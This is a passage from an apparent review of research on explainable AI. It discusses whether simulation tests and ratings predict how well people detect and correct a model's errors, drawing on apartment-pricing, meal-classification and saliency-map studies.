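A more general problem is that participants can succeed by trial and error. If a blind change works with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If *p* is 10%, someone with seven attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding. Arora and colleagues' participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review while watching the model's confidence change. Every group had this feedback, so it can't by itself explain why the word list helped, but it does make one person's flipped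 review poor evidence that they understood the model. Experimenters could score only the first edit, or hide the result until the participant commits to a change.

Limiting attempts would not have shown whether the people who labelled messages for Kulesza and colleagues understood the classifier, because they weren't guessing. They labelled messages using their knowledge of the subject, and the algorithm learned from those labels. Testing on unseen messages would not have shown this either, since a classifier that has learned from good labels should do well on new messages. The request for reasons separated them from the EluciDebug users. A participant who has to say what is wrong with the model before changing it, and predict how the change will affect several other cases, cannot rely on subject knowledge alone. The predictions are useful because stated reasons are an imperfect measure of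 understanding, as Baer and colleagues found.

Testing a repair on unseen cases shows whether it works beyond the examples the person used to make it. The study by He and colleagues included such a test. Without it, a participant who tuned a prompt to the ten tweets on the screen could have looked successful. The AGDebugger study had no such test, so each of its two successes shows only that someone rescued one run, not that the agents would do better on the next task.

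An employer may not need all of these controls. If a bank can test a new lending rule on thousands of past applications and undo it at no cost, it may not care whether the person who found the rule can explain it. Trial and error is less acceptable when each attempt has consequences. For example, AGDebugger can return an agent to an earlier message, but it can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

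## Comparing the tests on the same model

Arora and colleagues had the same people guess a model's outputs and edit its inputs, and found that a word list helped with the editing but not the guessing. Disagreements like this matter because ratings and simulation tests are much cheaper to run than tests of detection and repair. The cheaper tests could replace the others only if their results predict how people do on detection and repair.

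### Comparing groups and comparing people

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a ten-minute simulation quiz about its loan model can replace a long test of how well staff catch the model's bad decisions. The answer depends on what the bank is using the quiz to choose. If it is choosing between two explanations, the one that raises quiz scores must also help staff catch errors. If it is choosing an overseer, people who do well on the quiz must catch more errors than lower-scoring colleagues who saw the same explanation. The quiz can be useful for choosing explanations but not for choosing overseers, as with these six imaginary employees.

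| Employee | Saw an explanation | Outputs predicted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | no | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | no | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | no | 60% | 30% |

The explanation helps with both tasks. Employees who saw it average 80% on prediction and 70% on catching errors, compared with 50% and 40% for the others. But within each group, the best predictor catches the fewest errors, so a bank that promoted employee 3 or 6 because of their quiz scores would get the worst overseer in that group. Across all six employees, the correlation between the two scores is +.54, entirely because of the difference between the groups. The correlation that Kulesza and colleagues found may also come from a difference between groups.

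Researchers who develop explanation methods mostly want to compare methods rather than people. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) suggests validating computational metrics much as Colin and colleagues tested Deletion, by checking which metric's ranking of saliency maps best matches their ranking by users' prediction accuracy. The sample size in such a comparison is the number of methods, so testing three kinds of map on a thousand users still gives only three data points. Because the standard is prediction accuracy, a metric could also pass without indicating whether a map helps people catch errors.

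### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured simulation and correction in the same people. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total and preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, usually with help from a model. They always saw eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms, the square footage and the distance from the subway. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants learned that it used two of these facts (bathrooms and square footage), and others that it used all eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only the price it predicted. In the first two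 experiments, another group had no model.

The two-feature and eight-feature models predicted nearly the same prices. The researchers gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, rounded the displayed prices to the nearest $100,000, and almost always used apartments for which the rounded prices matched. Differences between the groups therefore come from how the models were presented, not from one model being better.

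The 1,250 participants in experiment 1 began with ten training apartments. For each, they saw the model's price, made their own estimate and then learned the real price. They then went through 12 new apartments. They guessed what price the model would give, saw the model's price, and estimated what the apartment had really sold for. If *m* is the model's price, *a* the actual price, *u_m* the participant's guess at the model's price and *u_a* the participant's own estimate, this gives three scores:

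- simulation error: |*m* − *u_m*|
- deviation from the model: |*m* − *u_a*|
- prediction error: |*a* − *u_a*|

The first ten new apartments were ordinary. The model priced them more accurately than most people did, so staying close to its price was usually wise. The table gives average scores for these ten.

| Model as presented | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
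| Two features, visible formula | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden formula | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible formula | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden formula | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

The visible two-feature model was clearly the easiest to simulate. But in the preregistered comparison, people didn't follow it more closely than the hidden eight-feature model. They didn't price apartments more accurately with it either. Having a model reduced people's errors by about $100,000, while the largest difference in error between presentations was $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

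### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test were unusual, and the model priced them far too high. On these, the researchers counted a large deviation from the model as a successful correction. They could see where the model would go wrong because they knew the two-feature formula:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Each extra bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price, regardless of the apartment's size. The researchers therefore invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the predicted price would be $816,000. The eight-feature model prices the three-bathroom apartment at $1,475,960, which also rounds to $1.5 million, so participants saw that price in every condition.

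People in all four groups thought the apartment was worth less than that, with group averages between $1.25 million and $1.48 million. But those who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than those who couldn't (*p* = .003). The researchers had expected the opposite. In Experiment 2, they repeated the test with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The result was the same (*p* < .001).

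The other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and it sold for $649,000, although the two-feature model predicted a price of $1,190,000. In both experiments, people who saw a formula made larger errors on this apartment than people who didn't, and people without any model did best.

### Removing the simulation step

Experiment 3, with 1,000 people, left out the guesses about the model. Participants first estimated the prices of all 12 apartments on their own. Only then did the researchers introduce the model and let them revise each estimate. This made it possible to calculate *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their initial estimate, *u₁*, towards the model's price:

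*w* = |*u₂* − *u₁*| / |*m* − *u₁*|

Here *u₂* is the revised estimate. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees the model predict $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a *w* of 0.5. On ordinary apartments, weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. On the unusual apartments, seeing the coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes (*p* = .85 for the apartment with three bathrooms).

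Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. One is information overload: a screen full of coefficients may draw attention away from an apartment's odd layout, and in experiment 3 people had already looked at each apartment without that distraction. The other is anchoring, the tendency of a visible number to pull later estimates towards it. In experiments 1 and 2, people made their final estimate with their guess at the model's price still on the screen, and those who had simulated the model well would have seen a very high number. In experiment 3, people saw their own earlier estimate instead.

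Experiment 4 tested these explanations with 800 people and the two-feature model, without a simulation task. Half of the participants saw a red message above each unusual apartment that said its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table gives average estimates.

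| Condition | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| *Price from the formula* | *$1.52 million* | *$1.14 million* |
| Visible formula, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden formula, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible formula, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden formula, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the model's price if they had seen the formula (*p* < .001 for both apartments). Anchoring on their own simulation can't have caused this, because they hadn't made one. Such anchoring may still have contributed to the effect in experiments 1 and 2.

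With the warning, the remaining differences were not significant, and the paper says that the effect of the visible formula disappeared. The evidence for this is stronger for the larger apartment, where the warning reduced the gap between the visible and hidden formula from about $110,000 to nothing. For the smaller apartment, the gap fell from about $110,000 to $50,000. By a rough calculation from the published tests, the reduction is about two and a half standard errors for the larger apartment and less than one and a half for the smaller one, so the warning may only have narrowed the gap for the smaller apartment.

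Once the warning told people where the problem was, those who saw the formula could discount the price about as well as the others, at least for the larger apartment. This suggests that the formula had stopped them from noticing the problem, rather than from knowing how to respond to it. Either information overload or reassurance would explain that. A person who can see the coefficients can check that three bathrooms at $350,000 each lead to a price of about $1.5 million, and may stop there, as the clerk did when he checked the loan model's approval of B. A warning would help in either case, and the researchers did not record how participants reasoned, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from these experiments.

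### Whether simulating well makes people correct badly

Weaker correction went with seeing the model's formula, whether or not people could use the formula to predict prices. The eight-feature model with a visible formula was the hardest of the four to simulate, yet seeing its formula still went with weaker correction. This is evidence against the idea that people get worse at correcting a model as they get better at predicting it. In experiment 1, the number of features also had a large effect on simulation but no clear effect on how far people moved from the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment.

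In experiment 1, people who saw the model's formula strayed about $12,000 further from its price on ordinary apartments than people who didn't (*p* = .016), even though its prices there were worth following. The difference in experiment 2 was similar but less certain (*p* = .07). Seeing the formula therefore led people to depart slightly more from the model's good prices and less from its bad one. This looks more like being worse at telling good prices from bad than a general tendency to accept the model's prices, although the researchers didn't plan this comparison and the difference on ordinary apartments is small.

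People who couldn't see the formula tended to underestimate the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment, apparently assuming that the model would allow for the odd layout. The banker made the same kind of mistake when she expected the loan model to refuse B. In both cases, people were wrong about the model because they had a sensible idea of the right answer. So when the model errs on an input, knowledge of the task can lead to both a bad simulation score and a good correction, without either causing the other.

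Learning the model can also change a person's idea of the right answer. In a small preliminary version of experiment 3, participants made an initial estimate for one apartment, saw the model and its price, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. Those with the visible two-feature model began making initial estimates closer to the model's price, which they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suspect they had learned the coefficients and were using them. This is useful on ordinary apartments, but an overseer who values bathrooms the way the model does no longer has the independent judgment needed to notice its error.

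All of these are comparisons between groups. The paper doesn't report whether, among people who saw the same presentation, those who simulated the model better corrected it more or less. The version published in 2021 comes with the data, so anyone could calculate this. A low correlation would be hard to interpret, though, because each person in experiments 1 and 2 corrected only two unusual apartments, and a score based on so little is mostly noise. Noise weakens a correlation roughly as follows, where a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise:

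observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the true correlation between people's ability to simulate the model and their ability to correct its errors is .60. If a simulation score based on ten apartments has a reliability of .80, and a correction score based on two unusual apartments has a reliability of .30, the observed correlation would be only about .29. A study would need many more faulty outputs per person to find out whether people who simulate the model well also correct its errors well.

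### What distance from the model's price measures

The researchers in these experiments measured how far people's estimates were from the model's price, without requiring anyone to say that the price was wrong. Someone who answers $1.2 million may have noticed the bathrooms, or may distrust models in general. The 2021 version states that a person can correct a price without understanding why the model got it wrong.

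The score also can't show whether people corrected by the right amount, because the invented apartments never sold. The study's materials include two real one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartments of about 750 to 790 square feet, which sold for $849,000 and $1,170,000. Compared with those prices, the $1.27 million that people settled on after the warning could be reasonable or still too high.

The score in experiments 1 and 2 also ignored direction, so an estimate of $1.8 million would have counted as a correction. The two-bathroom apartment, whose real price was $649,000 and which the model priced much higher, indicates how much this can matter. If everyone's estimate had been between those two prices, moving away from one would have meant moving towards the other by the same amount, so visible coefficients would have affected deviation and prediction error equally strongly, in opposite directions.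 In experiment 1, however, they clearly increased prediction error (*p* < .001) but had no clear effect on deviation (*p* = .24), so some people must have given estimates above the model's price or below the real one. Experiment 4 took direction into account and still found that people who saw the formula corrected less, so the main result probably doesn't depend on this flaw.

The small number of errors is a harder limit to get around. The study had thousands of participants but only three faulty prices, all caused by the model overvaluing bathrooms. A different fault might be easier to spot when participants can see the formula. For example, they might notice a negative coefficient for square footage before they looked at any apartment.

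The experiments also had no repair task. Participants could override a price but couldn't change the $350,000 coefficient. A visible formula should help with repairs, since a person has to know about the coefficient to change it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula to design apartments that the model would overprice. They were looking for a weakness in the model, while their participants were trying to price one apartment after another. The same display could therefore help a developer find a fault but make an overseer less likely to notice its effects.

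### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether a prediction test and a realistic decision task favour the same explanation. Both experiments used 24 photographs of meals. The question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated the AI and made it give the wrong answer for six of the plates.

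Both experiments compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 other people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations got photographs for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the other half.

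| Measure | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Prediction experiment* | | |
| AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| The same, when the explanation contained a mistake | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| *Decision experiment* | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
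| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

In the prediction experiment, people did equally well whether the AI showed photographs or listed ingredients, but they trusted and preferred the AI that showed photographs. In the decision experiment, people resisted the AI's mistakes much more often when it showed photographs (*p* = .01), but they put more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, and 63% preferred it.

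Prediction scores would have given a designer no reason to prefer either format. Trust ratings from the decision experiment would have led the designer to choose the format that was worse for catching errors. Trust ratings from the prediction experiment favoured the better format, but nothing in the study suggests that designers could count on this.

Because the question had only two possible answers, a correct decision means accepting the AI's answer when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. We can therefore apply the signal-detection formulas, which give a *d′* of about 1.10 for photographs and 0.83 for ingredients, and a bias *c* of −0.22 and −0.46 respectively. With photographs, people seem to have been somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones and less inclined to accept whatever the AI recommended.

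Participants couldn't have relied on knowledge of nutrition, since people without an AI answered only 46% of the questions correctly. But they could recognise food. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who sees four pictures of fries next to a plate of churros can tell that the AI has made a mistake. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that an explanation helps people detect errors only when they can combine it with something they already know about the task.

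Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments to attention. People must study an explanation to predict an AI's answer, but they can ignore it when making a decision. Participants in the prediction experiment found the lists of ingredients more demanding, so those making decisions may have skipped the effort and trusted the AI. In a small follow-up that offers some support for this account, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, studies that ask people to think aloud could overstate how much people use explanations at work.

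However, the prediction test may have been too confusing to separate a good format from a bad one. Participants could see the true fat content, so someone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored about 75%. Participants averaged 64%, and scored below 50% when the explanation contained a mistake. The explanations also differed between the experiments, revealing the AI's answer only in the decision experiment. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study shows only that this prediction test failed to reveal a difference that mattered for decisions, and other prediction tests might reveal it.

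### Ranking saliency maps by three kinds of measure

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports, behavioural tests and computational metrics in a single study. Each of the 166 participants saw only one of three popular kinds of saliency map (LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation). According to Baer and colleagues, the three types of measure did not agree on which map was best.

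This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the study compared only three maps. The same map would score best on two unrelated measures a third of the time by chance. Even if both measured exactly the same thing, different maps could score best when two were about equally good, because averages from small groups are noisy, and each map had only about 55 of the 166 participants if the groups were equal. The result is a good reason not to choose a map based on one measure, but it can't show how closely the measures are related. They may be related only under certain conditions, as ratings and prediction accuracy seemed to be in the study by Baer and colleagues.

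Another drawback of comparing existing methods, as Baer and colleagues point out, is that the saliency maps differ in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness. If people do better with Grad-CAM than with LIME, it could be because Grad-CAM's broad patches of colour are easier to read. To find out whether faithfulness matters, experimenters have to vary it while keeping everything else the same, as Baer and colleagues did.

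The behavioural test also has to be one where the explanation can affect people's performance. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Nguyen and colleagues, who found no relationship between computational metrics and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Participants often succeeded even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, probably because they could recognise what was in the picture. If people can pass a test without using the explanation, their scores will be unrelated to even a good measure of its quality.
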